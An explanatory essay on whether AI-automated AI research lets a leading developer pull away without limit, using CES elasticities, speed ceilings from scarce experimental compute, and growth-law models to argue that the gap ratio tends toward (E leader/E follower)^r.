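# How scarce inputs limit the gap between leading and trailing AI developers

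## Leaders, followers and the inputs to AI research

AI companies now use their current systems to help build the next ones. These systems write research code, run and monitor experiments, and sometimes suggest what to try. Better AI therefore speeds up the research that leads to better AI. The developer with the most capable systems at any given time is usually called the leader, and its rivals are called followers. The same terms apply to countries. AI's contribution to research raises the question of whether the leader will pull further ahead without limit. A large enough lead might let its holder dominate every rival, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

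A leading developer's head start could grow because its better AI gets more research done each month, which makes its AI improve faster still. On this argument, a follower going through the same process with weaker AI never matches the leader's pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that progress could accelerate this way through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, and that AI able to do all AI research might produce dramatically stronger successors within months. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) examines the speed-up already under way at Anthropic and notes that, if it compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

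Others expect a shortage of some input to limit the loop. Research needs experiments, chips and data as well as thinking, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists each of these as a possible bottleneck. If extra thinking cannot replace the scarce input, the leader's research speeds up for a while and then levels off at a pace set by that input. A follower later levels off in the same way, and the lead tends toward a finite ratio. Forethought accepts that limited computing power and long training runs would slow progress, but finds plausible ways around both, since better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. Much of the disagreement is about how much such workarounds can achieve.

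Followers may also not have to repeat the leader's work, because knowledge reaches them through publications, imitation, staff who change jobs and use of the leader's own models, a process called diffusion. Developers evidently take diffusion seriously. When the research organisation METR examined Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

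Revenue can weaken the limit that scarce inputs place on a leader, because better AI earns money that the leader can spend on more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate, economic feedback loop, which can operate within a single firm or across a whole economy. They expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the software loop.

### What goes into a research project

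OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the steps in AI research. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

Suppose a team believes it has found a better way to filter a language model's training text. Its project uses several inputs.

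Cognitive labour is the thinking involved in choosing the idea, writing the filter, reading the results and deciding whether to continue. People or AI systems can do it. AI systems need chips to do this work, and economists count those chips separately as inference compute.

Experimental compute is the computing power used to test the idea. The team trains a series of small models, some on the filtered text and some on the old text, and compares them. The term excludes the final training run and the chips that run AI systems acting as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%.

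Developers use training compute for the large final run that produces the finished model. Research progress is also measured in terms of training compute, using algorithmic efficiency, written A. A is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a filter that lets a model reach the same score with half the compute doubles A. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

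Data is what the model learns from, including raw text, expert-written answers, and practice tasks with checkable solutions. In the example, the team is trying to get more out of the data it already has.

Physical tests are tests that must be done outside a computer. Unlike a text filter, a new chip design needs them, because nobody knows exactly how well it works until a factory has made some chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect AI to take over chip research later than software research.

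Experiments, final training and AI systems that do research can all use the same stock of chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Developers can also move chips quickly between uses. OpenAI reported that when it placed security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the chips allotted to Astra-class work in the reinforcement-learning jobs it analysed fell by 59.2% within a week, and growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A developer short of experimental compute can therefore get more, but only by taking it from other parts of its research.

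### Substitutes, complements and the return to research

A shortage of one input matters less when other inputs can replace it. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps and a third may help a little, but a tenth has nothing to do. Bakers and ovens are complements, meaning that each is useful mainly alongside the other. Kneading by hand and kneading by machine are substitutes, so a bakery with enough of either can do without the other.

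The elasticity of substitution, written σ, puts a number on this. Hold output fixed and let the price of one input rise by 1% relative to another. A producer that minimises its costs will use relatively less of the dearer input, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio of the two changes. If bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of ovens and the bakery responds by using about 5% fewer bakers per oven, σ is about 0.5. There are three cases:

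- Below 1, the inputs are complements. With the number of ovens fixed, each further baker adds less, and output approaches a ceiling that no number of bakers can break.
- At exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but progress is expensive. Each percentage increase in bakers adds the same, smaller percentage to output. If bakers make up half of the bakery's costs, a hundred times as many bakers produce ten times as much bread.
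- Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough bakers could in principle make up for having no ovens at all. This is absurd for bread but not for kneading.

In AI research, cognitive labour plays the role of the bakers, and experimental compute, or any other input that AI cannot quickly multiply, plays the role of the ovens. The speed ceiling is the highest research speed that unlimited cognitive labour can reach while such an input stays fixed. It exists only if the elasticity of substitution between the inputs (σ) is below 1. Economists usually use a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function to combine the inputs into a single number, research effort (R).

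The amount of progress per unit of research effort changes over time, since the easier discoveries tend to come first. The return to research, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought reports an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, counting only cognitive inputs. At 1.2, doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.3, and across the range the multiple runs from 1.3 to 12. Cunningham and colleagues derive a rougher figure by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid as long as efficiency grows steadily. They take efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, which gives an r of 1.

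The value 1 matters once AI does all the research. If software twice as efficient then provides twice the research effort on the same chips, an r above 1 means each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the one before. If thinking and experiments are complements, however, twice the thinking provides less than twice the research effort, so an r above 1 is not enough by itself to make each doubling arrive sooner.

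Cunningham and colleagues build this into their test for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. They multiply r by two further elasticities, the response of research effort to AI capability and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. With the estimates available to them, this happens if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many benchmarks, raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold speed-up from AI. Even at face value, that speed-up comes to only about 9% a point when spread over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the true figure is rising.

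### Calendar lag and gap ratio

People measure a lead in two ways, which can diverge. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The gap ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's, where level here means algorithmic efficiency. If the leader's efficiency has grown by a constant factor g each year and the lag is t years, the gap ratio is g^t.

| Leader's growth per year | Ratio at a 3-month lag | Ratio at a 6-month lag | Ratio at a 12-month lag |
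|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 30-fold | 2.3 | 5.5 | 30 |

Most of the estimates of recent algorithmic progress in language models that Cunningham and colleagues collect are between threefold and tenfold a year. If progress accelerated sharply, from threefold to thirtyfold a year, the leader's algorithmic efficiency would go from 1.7 to 5.5 times that of a follower that stayed six months behind. To hold the ratio at 1.7, the follower would have to cut its lag to about two months.

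If efficiency and training compute multiply, a follower at a gap ratio of 5.5 can match the leader's model by using 5.5 times as much training compute. A follower with plenty of chips may be able to do this. Calculating that multiple from a lag of six months would also require knowing how fast the leader was progressing.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good described the feedback loop in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues object that an explosion does not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short.

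In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how far one AI project could get ahead of the others. Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, thought a single project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson saw innovation as the sum of many small advances made in many places, which developers trade and copy, so a whole economy would speed up more or less together.

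Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the argument a mathematical form in a 2017 paper on artificial intelligence and economic growth. They worked out when automation, including the automation of research, would make growth accelerate or even explode. They also showed that complementarity between tasks could prevent this, because the tasks that machines cannot yet improve take up a growing share of spending and come to determine how fast the whole economy grows.

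Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds applied this kind of model to AI development, with compute at its centre. Davidson modelled AI taking over research tasks a few at a time and asked how many years would separate AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them. This gave the dispute parameters that researchers could try to measure.

### How far AI has entered AI research

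The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). OpenAI took the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and counted how many the agents finished without human help. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may reflect better choices of task as well as better agents.

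Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success. At list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, consistent with Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Some of that increase reflects a move to more expensive models. In October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers would give up colleagues more readily than compute.

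People still supply most of the direction for AI research. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and said the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had found in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. It expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thought compute might matter more as other bottlenecks eased.

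None of these figures measures progress itself. METR tried to measure it at Anthropic, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though the estimated rate of improvement falls to 1.4 times the historical rate when the analysis includes other developers' models. A near doubling in the pace of progress looks modest beside OpenAI's spending on agents, which quadrupled in about two months. That is roughly what one would expect if thinking and the other inputs were complements, but the comparison is loose because it spans two companies and an hour of agent time is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. METR found no obvious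 bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

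## Why research speed levels off when one input stays scarce

Suppose a developer's AI systems supply ten times as much thinking next year, while the chips it uses for experiments stay the same. With these two inputs, the CES function gives the resulting research effort:

R = [w·E^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, E is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour. All three are multiples of their present levels, so each starts at 1. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how important experimental compute is at the present mix of inputs. If the developer divides its budget well, w is also the share of the budget that goes to experiments. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), ρ is negative when the inputs are complements and positive when they are substitutes.

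The ceiling comes from the negative exponent. When ρ is −1, for instance, L^ρ is 1/L, which shrinks toward zero as thinking grows. R then approaches [w·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to w^(1/ρ)·E. While experimental compute stays at 1, research effort therefore cannot exceed w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and a ρ of −1, this limit is 2, so unlimited thinking would at most double the pace of research.

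The table shows research speed as a multiple of today's, assuming equal weights, fixed experimental compute and speed proportional to research effort. The ceilings match those in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

| σ | ρ | Speed with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
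| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

At σ = 1, the function becomes R = E^w·L^(1−w). With equal weights, speed grows with the square root of thinking, without limit. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ grows with L and speed again has no ceiling.

The rows are close together at first. With ten times the thinking, research goes 2.4 times as fast at a σ of 0.71 and 3.2 times as fast with no ceiling, so a developer can learn little about its ceiling from the early stages of an acceleration. Forethought considers the difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of 0 minor until thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. But with a thousand times the thinking, research already goes 10 times as fast at a ρ of −0.2 and 32 times as fast at a ρ of 0.

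The weight on experiments also matters, although Forethought treats it as less important and sets it at a half throughout. At a σ of 0.71, raising the weight to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8, and reducing the weight to one-third raises the ceiling to 16. The ceiling is also proportional to E, so a developer that doubles its experimental compute doubles its ceiling, whatever the value of σ.

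### When the feedback loop stops accelerating

Acceleration can end long before research reaches its ceiling. The feedback loop depends on how much research speeds up when thinking grows by 1%. With equal weights, this speedup starts at 0.5% and shrinks as thinking becomes plentiful. At a σ of 0.71, it falls to 0.14% once thinking has grown a hundredfold.

Suppose each gain in algorithmic efficiency produces an equal gain in thinking. Progress then keeps accelerating only while the response of research speed to thinking, multiplied by the return to research r, exceeds 1. With an r of 3 and a σ of 0.71, acceleration stops once thinking has grown 5.7-fold, when research is about twice as fast as at the start. Similar reasoning may explain the research organisation Epoch AI's claim that a σ of 0.7 would make a software-driven explosion "fizzle out" after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.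 Forethought quotes this claim but could not fully reconstruct it.

Cunningham and colleagues note that an acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not keep doing so, because the elasticities in the loop can fall. They would still consider a temporary spurt notable. After the spurt, research effort slowly approaches its ceiling while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so the growth rate of efficiency declines.

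### Weak links

A function with two inputs is a simplification, because research consists of many tasks and AI takes them over at different times. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models the production of ideas as a set of such tasks. Machines perform the automated tasks and researchers perform the rest. A CES function with σ below 1 combines the tasks, so as machines multiply, the supply of researchers eventually limits how fast ideas are produced.

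Aghion and colleagues found that automating a fixed share of research tasks raises the level of research once but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, provided that ideas get harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate rises permanently, because the same researchers concentrate on ever fewer tasks. With σ above 1, by contrast, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without automation, because enough machines can stand in for researchers. This is one reason they give for treating σ below 1 as the natural case.

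Economists call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research: computers invert matrices at great speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much an economy gains if machines become infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks now account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

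(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the same formula as the speed ceiling, with 1 − s in place of the weight w. Cost shares are useful here because accountants can observe them, whereas the fraction of all tasks that machines perform is hard to count. Suppose infinitely productive machines took over cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy. Output would rise to 1.5 times its current level at a σ of 0.5, and to 3.4 times at a σ of 0.75. If the machines took over only software, which is about 2% of the economy, output would rise by 2% at a σ of 0.5.

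Those figures are for the whole economy, where cognitive work is a much smaller part of the total than in AI research. The same formula applies to AI research, but s is larger, so the ceiling is higher.

### Benjamin Jones's three quantities

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the task model to a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the most progress per dollar. The speedup from AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Jones measures bottlenecks with an exponent that plays the same role as ρ and mostly sets it at −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

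Amdahl's law in computer science has the same exponent. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, and a better chip makes that step instantaneous, the program runs 1.5 times as fast, which is the most any chip can achieve without speeding up the other steps.

A laboratory can do somewhat better than the program because it can move money. Suppose machines take a third of its research budget, and their productivity becomes infinite. The machine tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory spends the freed third on its other inputs and buys 50% more of them. Research then goes 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times without moving money. In general, moving the budget raises the exponent in the formula from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

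An AI developer can similarly free up chips for experiments by making its AI researchers more efficient. If experiments and AI researchers each use half of its chips, and the AI researchers come to need almost none, experimental compute can nearly double. At a σ of 0.71, that raises the ceiling on research speed from 5.7 to about 11. The developer can do this only once, because it can't free more chips than its AI researchers were using.

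Many research machines, such as telescopes and centrifuges, are not AI. These machines and the buildings take up part of the budget, and better software does not replace them. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks in the laboratory above, infinitely productive AI raises research speed by 44%.

Automating more human tasks speeds up research more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at their current tasks and also take over a quarter of the human tasks. Research then goes four times as fast. If they take over 90% of the human tasks instead, it goes 225 times as fast. Yet automation has little value if the machines are mediocre. In Jones's example, machines initially do half of all tasks for a third of the total cost. If they take over every remaining task with the same cost advantage, research goes only 2.25 times as fast.

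Jones also calculates what a tenfold acceleration in research would require when σ is 0.5. Machines would have to take over at least about half of the research tasks humans do, however productive they are at the tasks they perform. Taking over 60% would also require about a hundredfold rise in machine productivity, while at 80% a tenfold rise would be enough.

Jones cites as evidence for such strong bottlenecks research tools that already outperform people by many orders of magnitude. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. The argument is persuasive when a tool speeds up one task in a long chain, but less so for AI that can do most of the chain. Jones accepts that extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as software design,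 but expects experiments to hold back even superhuman AI in fields such as drug development and particle physics. AI research resembles both kinds of field because it produces software but depends on experiments.

### How automation raises the ceiling

The ceiling on research speed stays fixed only while the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which better AI keeps changing that division, while the number of human researchers, H, and the stock of chips that run AI researchers stay fixed. AI progress can then increase research by raising capability or efficiency. Tadepalli defines capability as the share m of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency as the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. Chips multiplied by efficiency give the effective AI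 workforce, X, counted in human-researcher equivalents.

Many earlier models merge capability and efficiency into one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Separating the two allows for tasks that no number of weaker researchers can do. Within a single task, the model still lets a larger number of researchers make up for lower quality.

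If the AI workforce were unlimited, research effort would reach a ceiling of

H/(1 − m)^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent is the same as in Benjamin Jones's model, because all the human researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times H when AI can do 50% of the tasks, 100 times H at 90% and 10,000 times H at 99%. Research effort also cannot exceed H + X, the total supply of human and AI researchers. The table below shows research effort under both limits, in multiples of H, for a σ of 0.5.

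| Tasks AI can do | AI workforce of 9H | AI workforce of 99H | Unlimited AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 55 | 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, an elevenfold increase in its workforce raises research effort by about a tenth, because the half that people must do limits the total. Making AI more capable can also fail to help. If the AI workforce is nine times the size of the human one, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing. The chips would be spread across so many tasks that people would have to return to some that AI can already do.

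Acceleration sustains itself only if both limits rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the effective AI workforce and the human ceiling, because the slower of the two eventually limits the pace of research. At a σ of 0.5, the ceiling doubles when the share of tasks that only people can do falls by 29%. At 0.8, where the bottleneck is weaker, a 13% fall is enough. Weaker bottlenecks therefore make it easier for gains in capability to raise the ceiling at the required rate, but they don't help gains in efficiency expand the AI workforce fast enough. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

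In the model, research is never fully automated, but it can accelerate indefinitely if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough. This extends the result of Aghion and colleagues for a fixed share of automated tasks, where the remaining human work eventually becomes the main constraint on research speed. A developer whose research appears to be levelling off may therefore only be between two rounds of automation.

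Tadepalli stresses that the model leaves out experimental compute. All of its chips run AI researchers. Tadepalli explains how cognitive labour, L in the function at the start of this section, could grow very large without more people or chips. If experiments and thinking are complements, research effort still cannot exceed w^(1/ρ)·E, however large L becomes. Automating the last human task would remove the limit imposed by people, but experiments would still limit research effort.

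### Short-run and long-run substitution

All these calculations assume that σ stays the same while the amount of thinking grows hundreds or thousands of times over. Economists favour a constant σ largely because it is mathematically convenient, and Forethought argues that this assumption makes the limits on AI research look tighter than they are. Its main reason is that firms reorganise around whatever is scarce. A bakery with too many bakers for its one oven can bake through the night, or switch to flatter loaves that need less oven time.

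Forethought takes this idea from a hypothesis Charles Jones proposed in 2003. In the short run, extra workers have too little equipment to use. In the long run, people invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs, so σ rises toward 1. An AI developer with abundant thinking could run smaller experiments, design each one more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. Forethought suggests that fast AI systems could do this reorganising in days or weeks instead of years, in which case the short run would hardly matter.

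Jones and Tonetti's model supports part of this argument. The σ between individual tasks can be low while the σ between machines and labour as a whole is higher, because firms respond to cheap machines by using them for more tasks. But Jones and Tonetti also report that estimates for machines and labour as a whole are almost always below 1, and the ones they cite fall between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the σ between tasks. Reorganisation therefore raises σ, but there is no evidence in these estimates that it raises σ to 1.

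Computers offer a longer-run test. Their share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti see this as what a σ below 1 would produce, since an input's share of income then falls as it becomes more abundant relative to its complements. But the fall is small, which favours Forethought. If the economy's computing power grew a hundredfold relative to other inputs over that period, the fall corresponds to a ρ of about −0.08, or a σ of 0.93. Faster growth in computing would put σ closer still to 1. This may be compatible with weak links if businesses supported computers' share of income by continually finding new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost 87% of its subsequent productivity growth, even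 with the same improvements in machines. Automating new tasks can evidently raise productivity a great deal, but these gains took decades.

Whether AI could compress those decades depends partly on what the new methods require. AI systems might devise them quickly if they need only better planning and code. But if developers have to run experiments to learn which small experiments predict the results of large ones, finding ways to save compute will also use compute. Forethought mentions an extreme case in which AI systems replace experimental chips by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. This shows that thinking can replace experiments in principle, but the AI systems also run on chips, and would need far more of them than the experiment would.

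Forethought also objects that most estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. With equal weights, doubling the amount of thinking speeds up research by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1. Only very good data could distinguish the two, yet unlimited thinking would only double research speed if σ is 0.5, and would raise it without limit if σ is 1. Because of the same uncertainty, the true ceiling could also be lower than a CES function implies, so the objection weakens the evidence for a tight limit but is not evidence for a loose one.

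Another objection is that the scarce input should be measured in experiments, since chips matter only because experiments run on them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI capability. E would then grow along with L, and the derivation of the ceiling, which holds E fixed, would no longer apply. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and better algorithms do not make those more numerous. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a strong reply to the claim that progress requires a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, but a weaker one to the claim that they help,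 since research staff and total computing power both grew over the same years and could have made up for the loss. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found thinking and compute to be strong substitutes when they counted all research compute, and near-perfect complements when they counted near-frontier experiments.

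Economic estimates also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI would supply smarter and faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at their company were as good as the best one there instead of the median. The median answer was six times. If the respondents imagined compute staying fixed, this speedup exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 for a σ of 0.71 with equal weights. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they illustrate how much the case against tight limits depends on the value of research judgement.

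Forethought's estimate also rests on judgement. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking, Forethought finds a speed ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. It therefore puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would place the ceiling at 32 times or higher. On this view, compute probably does limit research speed, but has little effect until an acceleration is well advanced. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year.

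## How a levelling-off leader produces a bounded gap

A speed ceiling limits how fast one developer can go. Its effect on a lead depends on how a second developer moves under the same limit, and most published models of AI improving AI follow only one developer. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this growth law:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises. R is research effort, as before. The exponent λ measures how well simultaneous effort adds up. At a λ of 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed, and below 1 some of the extra work duplicates other work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. The return to research, r, is λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues start from the same law, as does *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

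The calculations below apply this law to a leader and a follower, assuming that no knowledge passes between them. They are an illustration built from one-developer models, and nobody has fitted them to data on real rivals. Two published models track a pair of rivals, but for other purposes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how long a paused leader stays ahead of a follower that also learns from it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models deployment and investment as well as technology. The calculations here leave out these factors to show how scarce inputs alone affect a lead.

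### When the gap widens

Dividing the law by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = R^λ / A^β

More research effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it.

Suppose both developers have fully automated their research, and each has as many chips as the other for experiments and for running AI researchers. Each one's supply of thinking, L, then rises in proportion to its own efficiency. Both follow the same growth path, and the follower reaches each level of efficiency a fixed time after the leader. If the calendar lag is four months, it stays four months, and the gap ratio is the factor by which the leader's efficiency grew in its latest four months. The ratio rises when growth speeds up and falls when growth slows down.

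Whether growth speeds up depends on how much of research effort comes from AI labour. Let s be the percentage by which research effort rises when thinking rises by 1%. With the CES function,

s = (1 − w)·L^ρ / [w·E^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]

This is AI labour's share of research effort. When efficiency rises by 1%, thinking rises by 1%, so R^λ rises by λs% and A^β rises by β%. Growth speeds up if λs is larger than β, which is the same as

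s > 1/r

This is the exact condition for the gap ratio to widen when two developers are close together. When the gap is larger, the average of s between the follower's level and the leader's has to exceed 1/r.

If r is 1, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the ratio between two equally equipped developers that have both automated can grow only if s, AI labour's share of research effort, exceeds 1. That cannot happen while experiments contribute anything, so the ratio never grows. If r is 3, the ratio can grow only if s exceeds a third.

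When σ is below 1, s falls toward zero as thinking becomes plentiful, so it must eventually drop below 1/r, whatever r is. The gap can widen only slightly before then. In the earlier example, where r was 3 and σ was 0.71, acceleration stopped once efficiency had grown 5.7-fold. If λ is 1, the growth rate at that point is only 15% higher than at the start. A lead that began as a ratio of 2 could reach 2.2 at most, and would shrink afterwards. If σ is 0.83 instead, the growth rate keeps rising until efficiency has grown 32-fold, but the total rise is only a third. A ratio of 2 could then reach about 2.5.

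With a σ of exactly 1, s never falls. It stays at 1 − w, so everything depends on whether r times that share is above or below 1:

- Below 1, growth slows and two equal developers converge.
- At exactly 1, each grows at a constant rate. Equal developers keep whatever ratio they have, but a developer with more chips grows faster for ever and pulls away without limit.
- Above 1, growth keeps speeding up and the ratio has no bound.

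Forethought's simulations assume a σ of 1, and its figure of 1.2 for the return to research has already been multiplied by AI labour's share. Its median values are a λ of 0.6, a β of 0.25 and a share of a half, which give an r of 2.4 in the notation used here and 1.2 after multiplying by the share. With these values the gap widens slowly, as each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. A leader that starts at twice the follower's level would be at 2.7 times that level once the follower's software had improved a thousandfold. At the top of Forethought's range, where r times the share is 3.6, the same improvement would raise the ratio from 2 to about 94.

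Neither case would continue indefinitely. In Forethought's model, the return to research declines as software approaches the limits of what any algorithm can do. With the model's median values, progress starts to slow after training efficiency improves by a few orders of magnitude. Equal developers would begin to converge at that point even without a shortage of experiments.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a much more dramatic version of unbounded widening, in national output. The ratios between countries' outputs never change if every country grows at the same constant rate, but a bigger country pulls away if growth rates rise with output. The essay illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is the same for all countries. A country that starts with 20% more output than another has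 3 times as much once it has grown tenfold and 21 times as much once it has grown a hundredfold.

That equation makes the growth rate rise by 1% for every 1% rise in output. In Forethought's software model at median values, the growth rate rises by only 0.05% for every 1% rise in efficiency. Accelerating growth therefore quickly turns a small lead into a huge one only if the acceleration is steep and lasts.

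### The ratio in the long run

Once thinking is abundant and σ is below 1, each developer's research effort settles at w^(1/ρ)·E, where E is its own stock of experimental compute. To find the long-run gap, rearrange the growth law so that everything about efficiency is on one side, and add up both sides over time:

A^β = β × (the sum of R^λ over all past research)

When λ is 1, this makes efficiency proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. The gap ratio is therefore the ratio of the leader's cumulative effort to the follower's, raised to the power r.

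A head start is a fixed amount of extra research in the leader's total. Both totals keep growing, and the head start becomes a smaller and smaller part of them. In the end only the yearly additions matter, and those are proportional to experimental compute. The factor w^(1/ρ) is the same for both developers and cancels. With a λ other than 1, the leader's yearly additions exceed the follower's by a factor of (E leader/E follower)^λ, and taking the root 1/β gives the same answer:

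long-run gap ratio = (E leader / E follower)^r

Two developers with equal experimental compute converge to the same level, no matter how far ahead one once was. If the leader has three times as much, the ratio between them tends to 3 when r is 1 and to 27 when r is 3. The chips that run AI researchers do not appear in the formula, because once thinking is abundant, more of it adds almost nothing.

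A bounded gap can therefore be very large. At a ratio of 27, the follower would need 27 times the leader's training compute to match the leader's model. A follower with a third of the leader's experimental compute probably has less training compute as well. If it also has a third of the leader's training compute, its best model would have 1/81 of the leader's effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

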